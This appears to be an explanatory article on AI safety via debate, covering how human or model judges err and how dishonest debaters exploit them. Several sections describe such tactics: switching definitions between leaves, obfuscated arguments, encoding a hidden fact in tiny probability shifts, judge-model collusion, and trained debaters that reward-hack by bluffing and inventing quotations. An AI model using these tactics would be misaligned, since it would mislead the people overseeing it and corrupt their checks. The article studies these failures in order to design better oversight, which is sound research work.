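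Formally, the human oracle is a function *H*, which in the 2018 paper takes a statement and returns true or false. Later work writes *H* : *X* → Δ*Y*, meaning that *H* takes a question from a set *X* and returns a probability for each possible answer in a set *Y*, such as a 75% chance that a person will call a study flawed.

A second function, *M*, represents the whole argument. Buhl and colleagues describe it as a computation that splits every claim in every possible way and asks the judge about every leaf. This would take too much computation to run, so debate is meant to reach the same result by following a single branch. The result, *M*(*H*), depends on the judge's answers. If it is false because *H* is wrong, a debate that reproduces it perfectly will also give a false answer.

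Buhl and colleagues therefore assume what they call good human input, meaning that people, or models simulating people, "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers, over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". A developer could test this assumption with trial debates. In mathematics, the developer can compare the judge's rulings with known answers, but good results there may not carry over to other fields. Where there are no known answers, the developer can check for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be.

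A model that stands in for the judge needs a separate test. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that it could deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps by colluding with the model being trained. They would try to show that the judge model isn't capable of such deception, but they leave open whether this argument would work for a very capable judge.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

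Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 paper, proposed a way to tolerate some of the judge's errors in his May 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. The developer doesn't need to know which questions *H* gets wrong.

In this version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a set of questions that covers at most a fraction ε of those drawn from μ. Whenever *H* is asked a question in this set, Bob may replace *H*'s answer with any other.

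Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and the judge gets 100 of them wrong, so ε is 1%. The judge wrongly believes, for example, that 91 is prime. If Alice builds a false argument on this belief, Bob can put the question "Is 91 prime?" in his set and change the answer to no. His set has room for all 100 errors, so he can defeat any argument that depends on them.

Bob may also replace correct answers, and Alice has to be able to win anyway. Suppose her claim is true if the answer to most of 500 leaf questions is yes, and the judge correctly answers yes to all of them. Bob can change 100 answers, but the other 400 are still yes, so Alice wins. If her claim depends on only 100 questions, Bob can change every answer, and she loses even though she is right.

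Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions. Debaters with limited computing power could use only sets that they can describe efficiently. Irving suspects that the protocol would still offer some protection then, but he isn't confident.

### The questions that reach the judge

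The error rate depends on which questions we count. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the leaves that trained debaters reach. He expects the two to be very different.

Suppose the judge is again wrong on 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions. After training, half of all leaves fall among those 100. The judge is wrong on that half and right on the rest, so its error rate is 50% in debates, though still 1% on ordinary questions.

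A debater doesn't need a huge number of possible leaves to do this. Suppose each leaf independently has a 1% chance of being one that the judge gets wrong in Alice's favour, and Alice can recognise such leaves. With 69 leaves to choose from, she has a 50% chance of finding at least one, and with 300 she has a 95% chance. She doesn't have to understand why the judge makes these errors, because training rewards whatever wins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect when AI agents do safety research, with optimisation concentrating their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

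The choice of distribution also determines how many of the judge's errors Bob can correct by overruling the judge. In this example, he can correct only about one in fifty if his set may cover 1% of the leaves in actual debates, but all of them if it may cover 1% of ordinary questions. However, if an honest Alice is working on an unfamiliar research problem, the leaves she needs may all fall within some rare 1% of ordinary questions, and Bob could then change every answer she relies on.

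A developer can learn the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, but may not know the natural one. Irving notes that the limit on the judge's errors remains an assumption in either case.

### A saved copy of Bob

Even if the developer knows μ, Bob can't list his whole set, because it may include too many questions. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. Once the debaters know the main question, the system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever a leaf question comes up, the system asks Cliff whether he rejects it and then resets him, so his answer can't depend on earlier ones. If he rejects it, Bob decides the answer.

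To enforce the limit, the system first gives Cliff a random sample of questions from μ. If he is allowed to reject at most 1% of questions but rejects 30 out of 1,000, he has almost certainly exceeded the limit.

The system saves Cliff before Alice has made her argument, so he needs a lot of foresight to work out which of the judge's errors she might exploit. Irving suggests building up Cliff's decisions gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how to do this. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the system can't simply give each branch its own share of the rejections.

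### How large should ε be?

In a comment on Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment. Many of the questions that developers would want to ask people have no known correct answers to compare with people's responses.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, for example by giving a team of experts extra time. If they also know μ, which Irving admits is hard, they can use these answers to estimate ε. This method would miss any errors that the experts share with the original judges.

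Irving's other suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He concedes that this option "isn't amazing". The resulting ε lets the system make progress, but it may be too low to give the protection the system needs. If people are wrong on 3% of questions but progress stops once ε reaches 2%, the developer will choose a value below 2%, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

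Dai also asked what kinds of true claims would survive Bob's changes. He offered a pessimistic analogy that replaces the human oracle with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice claims that a certain program stops but can't prove it herself. The oracle's answers about that program and any others relevant to it are only a tiny fraction of all its answers, so Bob can change every relevant one. Alice then loses even if she is right.

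Dai wasn't sure how relevant this analogy is, and he asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the main question. In the version with Cliff, Bob does. Irving's reply doesn't address the analogy. If the analogy applies to human judgement, letting Bob overrule the judge would block many true answers that depend on a few specialised judgements, though it also protects against lies.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that debate needs a more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their answers in a particular direction. A debater who can manipulate the judge may therefore create errors as well as find existing ones.

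### Can a model replace the human judge?

Human judges are expensive, so in 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict their verdicts and having it judge most debates. Developers could measure how closely the model matches a person by showing both the same debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and existing models as judges of the same set of debates. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, and for each topic wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

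About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, a judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to think that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. The debate gives such judges a chance to change their minds.

The 507 human participants were not experts, and each judged one debate or consultancy. The table shows results from some of the conditions. Carro and colleagues combined individual judges' verdicts to get the group votes.

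| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant for individual judges and for both kinds of vote, but not for the related subtopics. Guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is still modest. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

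The judges' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. People who had read a debate were correct in 61.3% of all their verdicts, and in 74.0% of those where their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. This offers some support for the 2018 suggestion to identify questions that people can't judge confidently. However, keeping only the confident verdicts would mean discarding many, since only 27.6% had a confidence of 85 or more.

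The models started with much more knowledge of the topics.

| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The other five models in the table ended up more accurate than the human judges, so the contrast in the paper's title is about improvement, not final accuracy. Carro and colleagues think the models probably knew many of the facts from training and so had little to gain.

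The group also instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief, so that they would have something to correct. Among judges with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the group told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason to.

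Taking a vote among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve accuracy significantly either. Discussion after the debate led to a significant improvement only in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone. Copies of one model are likely to share its errors, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make.

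Khan and colleagues found the opposite in their hidden-passage debates. Model judges gained a lot from debate, but people were more accurate in every condition. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. A leaf that rests on intuition often requires the judge to give up a belief, because both debaters may already have presented all the relevant facts.

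Model judges can also err mainly in one direction. Elasky and colleagues found that in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from approving wrong solutions. Training can exploit such a tendency, as it did in the baseline runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

A developer therefore can't choose a replacement for human judges by accuracy alone. A model may score well because it already knows the answers, which doesn't help on questions where it doesn't. Carro and colleagues' results are evidence against using an existing model as a simulated person without testing it. They are weaker evidence against using a model trained to predict human verdicts, which the group didn't test. The debaters in this study also defended assigned statements and hadn't trained against the judges. A developer would need to compare people and the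 model on leaves from trained debaters, and repeat the comparison as further training changes those leaves.

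## How does a dishonest debater steer toward a leaf that only looks checkable?

A dishonest debater can look for leaves that the judge tends to get wrong, but she can also win even when the judge checks the leaf correctly. The judge may confirm a statement in one sense while the argument uses it in another, or check a sound step and never reach the false one. Much of what researchers know about these tactics comes from human debates that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019.

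Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The group wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Its members mostly tested the rules on themselves. When a debate failed, they worked out why, changed the rules and tried again. They reported what they saw in practice and didn't take controlled measurements, so their findings show that a tactic can work but not how often.

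The earliest debates were free-form and didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater often avoided the weak point. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent delayed an answer by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a new question. Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debaters choose one claim and continue with only that claim. This made evasion harder but ambiguous wording more useful to the dishonest side.

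### One phrase, two meanings

In the iceberg problem, a block of ice with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. In fact, the water level stays the same.

Suppose the iceberg weighs nine tonnes. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so nine cubic metres of the iceberg lie below the waterline, including part of the bubble.

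| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 7 m³ | 9 m³ |
| Air | 2 m³ | 0 m³ |
| Total | 9 m³ | 9 m³ |

Alice claims that "the iceberg's displacement" increases and concludes that the water rises. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water level depends on the total displacement of ice and air, which does not. If Bob disputes the claim, Alice says she meant the ice alone, and if he disputes the conclusion, she says she meant the whole iceberg, since an increase in its displacement would raise the water. The judge therefore sees a true statement whichever part becomes the leaf.

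Bob can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably when arguments were limited to 250 characters. The judge also can't rule against whoever is ambiguous, because the honest debater has the same limit and will be ambiguous too.

Cross-examination forces Alice to commit to one meaning of "displacement". Bob asks a saved copy of her whether the word covers the ice and the air or only the ice, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will dispute. If it answers "only the ice", Bob disputes the step from displacement to spilling water. If it answers "ice and air", he disputes the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers Bob chooses to show.

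In theory, cross-examination lets the same judge handle NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and is probably larger. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation whose intermediate states are too large to describe to the judge in full. A short description that leaves thirty yes-or-no details open has about a billion possible readings, and Bob can't rule them out one by one. With cross-examination, he only has to ask about the details that matter at the step he has reached.

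Barnes and colleagues expect that some dishonest strategy may still defeat cross-examination, probably through evasion. For example, Alice's copy might reply that the question is badly framed. Bob can show the judge this reply, which should stop Alice from relying on the claim, but only if the judge recognises the reply as evasive. The theoretical argument also assumes that the debaters are copies of each other, which lets Bob predict how Alice's copies will answer.

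The rules can hurt an honest Alice as well. They let Bob ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If she words one answer in twenty carelessly, he has a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer.

Training may also be unstable, because each debater benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent's copies but consistent with its own. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but can't agree on one in secret. They think this kind of game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change its own.

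People can't save copies of themselves, so the group proposed a substitute in which each debater has a partner outside the room. If Bob suspects that Alice changed her meaning, her partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Bob's partner then sees Alice's answer and her partner's, and Bob's team wins if Bob's partner can tell which is which. The group had not tried this. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should make the accusation, whether or not it is true.

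### A definition that changes between leaves

The iceberg tactic relies on one vague phrase, but an argument can also mislead when every leaf is precise. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater may define the same term differently across subclaims, and that judges who see only the leaves might not notice.

Suppose Alice claims that unemployment in a town has fallen by a third since 2020, from 900 people to 600. These are the town's figures.

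| Definition of "unemployed" | 2020 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for work | 900 | 950 |
| Receiving benefits | 550 | 600 |

Unemployment has risen by either definition. But if the debate ends on the 2020 figure, the judge looks it up and finds that 900 people were looking for work. If it ends on today's figure, the judge finds that 600 people receive benefits. Both leaves are true, and a judge who sees only one of them has no reason to object.

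Checking more leaves doesn't solve this. Even a judge who ruled on every leaf of every possible breakdown could accept Alice's claim, if the judge considered each leaf separately.

Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination avoids the problem. Bob can ask a saved copy of Alice what "unemployed" means in both claims. If the copy gives one definition for both, one of her figures is false. If it gives two, her figures no longer show a fall. However, Bob has to suspect the change in meaning before he can ask about it.

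### True leaves, wrong breakdown

Alice can also keep every definition fixed and split the question wrongly. Suppose a driver travels 60 kilometres at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h. Alice says the average speed was 45 km/h and offers three subclaims: the driver went out at 60, came back at 30, and the mean of 60 and 30 is 45. All three are true, and the judge can check each in seconds. But the trip out took one hour and the trip back took two, so the driver covered 120 kilometres in three hours and averaged 40 km/h.

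Bob can't point to a false leaf because the flaw is in the step from the leaves to the answer, where Alice assumes that the two speeds count equally. Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest arguments like this, in which each claim was true but the conclusion was wrong. They also noticed that the honest side did worse when it only attacked such an argument than when it presented its own argument.

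Their rules therefore have both debaters argue for their own answers at the same time and then object to each other's arguments. Bob can put his own calculation, 120 divided by 3, next to Alice's, and he can object to the structure of her argument as a whole. By the end of 2020, the group had added a question to every round: given what both sides have said in this round, which answer is better? If the debate continues on that question, the link becomes a separate claim that speeds of 60 and 30 over equal distances average 45, which the judge can work out is false.

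The remedy works here because the judge knows how to calculate an average speed. In an unfamiliar field, the link may be the part of the argument that the judge understands least. A dishonest Bob can also call any sound breakdown misleading, and the judge must then rule on a link that nobody would otherwise have questioned. A commenter on the 2019 report similarly expects debaters whose false claim has been exposed to start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

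### A false step that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument contains a false step that the judge would recognise on seeing it, but neither debater can find it.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can run a standard test that proves her wrong without revealing either factor. Alice then splits her claim into two smaller ones, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he always could, he could find a factor by repeated halving. He therefore has to guess about a thousand times in a row, and the debate almost certainly ends on a single candidate that doesn't divide the number. The judge can confirm this with one division, so Alice wins.

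In this example, Bob could show the judge the test instead. The physics debates were harder. In one, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Beth Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go further. Arguing the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. The judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but would then have been weighing two large arguments against each other, which recursion is meant to avoid.

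To build such an argument for a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She can split each of them again in a similar way, and exactly one leaf will still be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, so a leaf chosen at random is true 99.9% of the time.

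*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise says that the opponent, Bob, can do no better than guess. He can tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say this about a long and sound argument. The judge will reject honest arguments if she believes him and accept obfuscated ones if she insists on seeing the error.

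*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents the main proposed counter, in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice states her subclaims, Bob gives each a probability of being true, and Alice chooses which one to debate next, ideally one where his probability is badly wrong. If there is one error among 1,024 leaves, Bob can give each leaf a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't easily pick the leaf where his probability is far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities.

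This protocol does not stop a debater from changing the definition of "unemployed". Buhl and colleagues say it lacks the defence that cross-examination provides, and they hope a future protocol will combine the two. For now, using either one alone leaves a known tactic open to a dishonest debater.

### True evidence that suggests something else

A debater can also mislead the judge when the leaves, the links and the verdict are all correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not part of the question. Many true findings would show that the bridge is unsafe, and she can choose the ones that hint at neglect, such as rusted bolts. Bob can't win by objecting, because everything she says is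 true and relevant. The harm may come later, if the same judge has to decide who pays for the repairs.

In Holland and colleagues' model, Alice has a task objective, such as winning the debate, and a hidden objective. She maximises Φ + λΨ, where Φ is her success at the task, Ψ is her success at the hidden objective and λ is the weight she gives the hidden objective. She considers only strategies that keep her expected success at the task above a set level. They measure Ψ by how much the judge's view of the debate reveals about a hidden yes-or-no fact, here whether neglect caused the damage.

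They apply the model to the doubly-efficient protocol for human answers, where the judge checks Alice's stated probabilities against a sample of people's answers, so the rules must tolerate small errors. Alice can use this tolerance by adding an amount Δ to every probability if neglect caused the damage and subtracting it if not. In the best case for the protocol, where *K* = 1, she can shift each probability by just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, with almost no effect on her chance of winning.

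A single shift of this size reveals almost nothing, but the shifts add up over many steps, just as enough tosses reveal that a coin is slightly biased. Holland and colleagues prove that over *T* steps, the amount revealed is at least on the order of *h* × min(1, Δ²*T*), where *h* is the judge's initial uncertainty about the hidden fact and Δ is the size of the shift. Doubling the number of steps doubles this lower bound, and doubling the shift quadruples it, until it levels off. At a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so the result mainly concerns very long debates. Larger shifts reveal more per step, but they also make Bob more likely to catch Alice.

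As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over the last *W* steps as well as a single figure. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average, but a constant shift remains. With a window of 10,000 steps and *K* = 1, a shift of 1/15,000 or more reduces Alice's chance of winning to at most 1 in 150. To reveal as much with smaller shifts, she would need about 39 times as many steps. However, the judge has more work to do, because he has to check the whole window, and the guaranteed chance of winning for an honest Alice with a true claim drops slightly, from two thirds to three fifths.

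Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied. The check shouldn't be hard to get around. If Alice shifted odd-numbered steps up and even-numbered steps down, or the reverse, the errors would cancel in Bob's average, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

The paper contains no experiments, and its measure captures how much Alice leaks information better than how much she misleads the judge. Her shifts depend on what really caused the damage, so a judge who decoded them would learn something true. A footnote suggests how to measure whether she pushes the judge toward a belief of her choice, but the theorems don't cover this.

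Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar gap in their safety case. They would check an AI system's research paper by debating questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, but they concede that this might miss true but subtly misleading claims. They think that debating each action the system takes while preparing the paper would reduce the problem somewhat, but might still miss harm that comes from many small choices, each harmless on its own.

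### Do trained debaters find these tactics by themselves?

The dishonest debaters in 2019 were people assigned to defend a wrong answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide only limited evidence on whether AI debaters learn the same tactics when nobody suggests them.

The closest case is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Some versions of Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious errors, while others had to make the strongest case against Alice. Both ended up behaving the same way, because Bob got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He learned to point out steps that Alice had really skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but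 rarely a majority. This resembles the iceberg tactic, except that Bob used an ambiguity in the question to attack an answer that could be correct.

Bob's tactics were cruder when the group weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. He mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. A program would have caught the invented quotations by checking them against her solution and the problem. The group instead gave Alice a second speech to reply. This brought her accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge, although she also learned to write in capitals and accuse Bob.

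In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate. The group thinks that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. It also cites a concurrent experiment in which a critic learned to win with unfounded objections. In the version with two critiques, that critic learned to call a solution correct at first and incorrect in its final speech, when the other side could no longer reply.

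*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a different kind of optimisation, which evolves the debaters' instructions. In debates about a text the judge couldn't see, several of the evolved instructions told the debater to begin by posing as the leading authority on the topic. The judge had no way to check such a claim.

None of these debates was recursive, so the debaters could not change a definition between leaves or hide an error in a large tree. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did train models on recursive prover-estimator debates, using questions from QuALITY. They write in their abstract that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Their results provide little evidence of exploitation, since the prover barely changed during training and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In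 the debate they print, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the claims they are supposed to support, apparently because the model was too weak to break a claim down properly.

Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation. They used shallow trees and small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They recommend testing for obfuscation on deep trees with deliberately hidden flaws, but only once the models can learn the game reliably.

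## How do designers restrict the leaves a debate may end on?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate that ends on a leaf the judge can verify directly. One AI system has written a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and the coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation doesn't match the version of the library in use. The judge can look up that version without reading the rest of the change.

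A less helpful debater could have moved the dispute to whether the change is "well tested", which is much harder to settle. Designers try to prevent this with rules about what debaters may say, who chooses the next claim, and how much an argument may rely on any one claim.

### Rules about what debaters may say

Some rules limit the evidence debaters can use. In the digit game, they may not reveal black pixels, and the mathematics judge has a rule against unproved advanced results. The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues limited the form of an argument. Each argument had to consist of two to four claims and fit into 250 characters, including the claim it supported. Debaters had another 250 characters for objections.

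The judge's final question also had a fixed form. The judge decided only whether a claim was more accurate and helpful with the opponent's objection attached, not whether the claim was true. This lets the judge rule on claims that are neither quite true nor quite false. For example, a judge who doesn't know what a repair should cost can still see that an estimate is more helpful with a warning that it leaves out labour.

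The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Anything both debaters accept therefore counts as true, and a debater the judge catches lying loses. Barnes and colleagues admit that the assumption may be false, but argue that this doesn't change which strategy is best, as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy when one side is honest. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect training, where both debaters may lie.

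The trusted references to earlier passages also save space, because a debater can make short statements such as "(3) implies (4)". They guarantee the exact words but not their meaning, so a phrase like "the iceberg's displacement" stays ambiguous unless cross-examination has clarified it.

### Who chooses the next claim

A debate can miss a false claim if the wrong debater chooses where it goes next. Designers have tried several arrangements.

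| Rules | Who chooses the next claim |
|---|---|
| Halving a computation (2018) | Bob, who knows which half is wrong |
| Physics debates between people (2019) | The dishonest debater |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Alice, after Bob has given each subclaim a probability |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues (2026) | Bob, at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure |

In the 2019 debates, both sides objected to parts of each other's arguments. A debater could concede an objection, which then became part of the argument, or challenge it. The next round had to address one of the challenged objections. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing which one, so they let the dishonest debater choose as a conservative test. If the honest side wins under that rule, it should also win under a more favourable one.

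Suppose the honest debater raises three objections, with a 90%, 80% and 50% chance of winning if the debate continues on them. The dishonest debater challenges all three and picks the last, so the honest debater's chance is 50%. Without that objection, it would have been 80%. Under this rule, raising a weak objection can therefore hurt the honest debater even when the objection is correct. The dishonest debater may also pick an objection he raised himself, provided the honest side challenged it, to move the debate away from his own argument.

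This rule works in an experiment, where the organisers know which debater is dishonest, but nobody knows this in training. Choosing a debater at random avoids this problem, but it lets a dishonest debater return to the same question whenever it is his turn.

### Blocking claims that people get wrong

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong. They list this among the open problems for debate and don't describe a mechanism for it.

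A block could help when the judge's intuition is unreliable. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Alice claims that somebody who tests positive probably has the disease, and a judge who relies on intuition may well agree. If Bob can block intuitive judgements of probability, Alice has to split her claim into counts. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So only 9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease, or about 8%. The judge can check each of these numbers and see that Alice's claim is false, so she loses.

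The block works here because the claim has smaller parts that people get right. If Alice correctly says that a narrator resents her sister, she may have no smaller claims to split it into, and a dishonest Bob could win by blocking it. The protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* lets Bob overrule the judge on only a small share of questions. A block on a whole type of claim would need a similar limit. The debaters may also disagree about whether a claim belongs to the blocked type, and the judge would have to settle that first.

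Designers can also restrict the questions on which they use debate. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. Barnes and colleagues looked for physics problems with one clearly correct answer. While constructing the dishonest argument for several promising problems, they discovered that the question was underspecified and a different answer was also reasonable. They hoped to fix such questions by rewording them. Success on the reworded questions would provide little evidence about how debate handles questions that nobody has corrected.

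### Ruling out delicate arguments

Prover-estimator debate restricts the argument above the leaf. Bob can defeat Alice by giving low probabilities to many of her subclaims, so she needs an argument that still holds if each subclaim is slightly less certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. For example, a coder would have to supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if no single test is convincing. An honest Alice loses if her only argument is unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. Chen, Li and Xun found an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper, caused by its definition of stability, and fixed it in time for the July 2026 version.

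With Brown-Cohen, the three also designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, which they published in 2026. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a combining rule that says how the answers to subclaims determine the answer to a claim. The rule may require every subclaim to be true, or only a majority. Each round then has these steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each.
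2. She loses if the combining rule rejects her decomposition, or if her answers don't lead to the result she claimed.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and it becomes the next claim.

After *d* rounds, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

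The combining rule may reject a correct decomposition if it is hard to verify that the subclaims settle the question. It should reject an argument like the one about the driver, in which two true speeds and a true average lead to a wrong conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that the rule never accepts a decomposition in which correct answers lead to the wrong result. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a faulty link that people mistake for a sound one.

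### Working out the sensitivity

In the published papers example, the combining rule is a majority vote. With 99 papers, at least 50 must be correct and support Alice's statistical assumption. If she is lying about the assumption, at most 49 do. The table shows how many papers she must then have misdescribed, depending on how many she claims are correct and support it.

| Papers Alice counts | Misdescribed papers, at least | Chance that a random check finds one | Sensitivity |
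|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50.0 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice loses at once if she counts 50 or 55 papers, even if her count is correct.

Li and colleagues define sensitivity so that it works for any combining rule. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. The weights in any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the result must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. Researchers in query complexity, the study of how many queries an algorithm must make, call this number the fractional block sensitivity.

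Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's result is false but all her steps follow the rules, reversing her wrong answers changes the result, so their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights matter when some evidence counts more than the rest. Suppose a large trial has three votes and four small studies have one each. Alice needs four of the seven votes and claims all seven. Her result is false only if the trial and at least one small study are false, or all four small studies are. The best weights are 3/4 for the trial and 1/4 for each small study, which add up to 1.75. Bob therefore picks the trial with probability 3/7 and each small study with probability 1/7. If Alice's result is false, he has at least a 4/7 chance (57%) of picking a false item. If he picked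 each of the five items with equal probability, his chance could be as low as 40%.

To make this calculation, Bob needs to know only how the result depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. He can therefore use the protocol against an argument whose flaw he cannot find. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. Both properties are improvements on prover-estimator debate.

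Counting papers also treats each one as independent evidence. If 30 of Alice's 66 papers reanalyse the same survey, each may be correct and still add little to the others. If the survey is flawed, all 30 are wrong and Bob is more likely to pick a wrong one. But if the survey is merely unrepresentative and the judge accepts each paper on its own terms, the majority includes the same evidence 30 times. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

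### How many questions the judge has to answer

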